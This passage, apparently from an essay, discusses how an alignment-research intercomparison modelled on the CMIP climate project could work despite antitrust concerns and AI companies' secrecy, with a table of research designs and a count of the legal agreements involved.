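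In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published *AI & Antitrust*, in which most of the antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for an intercomparison. Regulators could say, for example, that companies may send results to an independent organiser, which publishes them to everyone at once, and that each company must decide for itself how to respond. An exemption would matter more for an agreement to delay or withhold models, which a comparison of techniques doesn't need. Until regulators issue such guidance, a cautious company lawyer may still advise against joining, and the lawsuit makes that advice easier to give.

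### What secrecy rules out

| Design | Effect of secrecy |
|---|---|
| Any technique on open models | None |
| Published training techniques, which each company applies to its own model | A small extra cost, because someone has to check the company's runs |
| A finished auditing or interpretability method on a private model | A larger extra cost for an enclave or visiting evaluators |
| Exploratory interpretability research on a private model | Possible only inside the company, where outsiders can't check most of the evidence |
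| Retraining of a private model by outside groups on their own computers | Ruled out for now |
| A public archive of the best models' weights and activations | Ruled out for now |

CMIP's public archive is therefore the part of the climate project that companies are least likely to copy. An alignment project could keep a similar archive for open models, but for private models it could publish only the results that the companies agreed to release. Researchers who later wanted to study something else would need the companies' permission to run the models again.

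The amount of extra work would also depend on how the organisers arranged it. Suppose ten groups want to test their methods on private models from three companies. If every group negotiates with every company, they need 30 legal agreements and 30 code reviews. If the organisers write one agreement and one standard interface, each company approves them once and each group shows once that its code fits, for a total of three approvals and ten compatibility checks. Companies might still insist on reviewing each group's code, but they would be checking a short addition to software they already knew.
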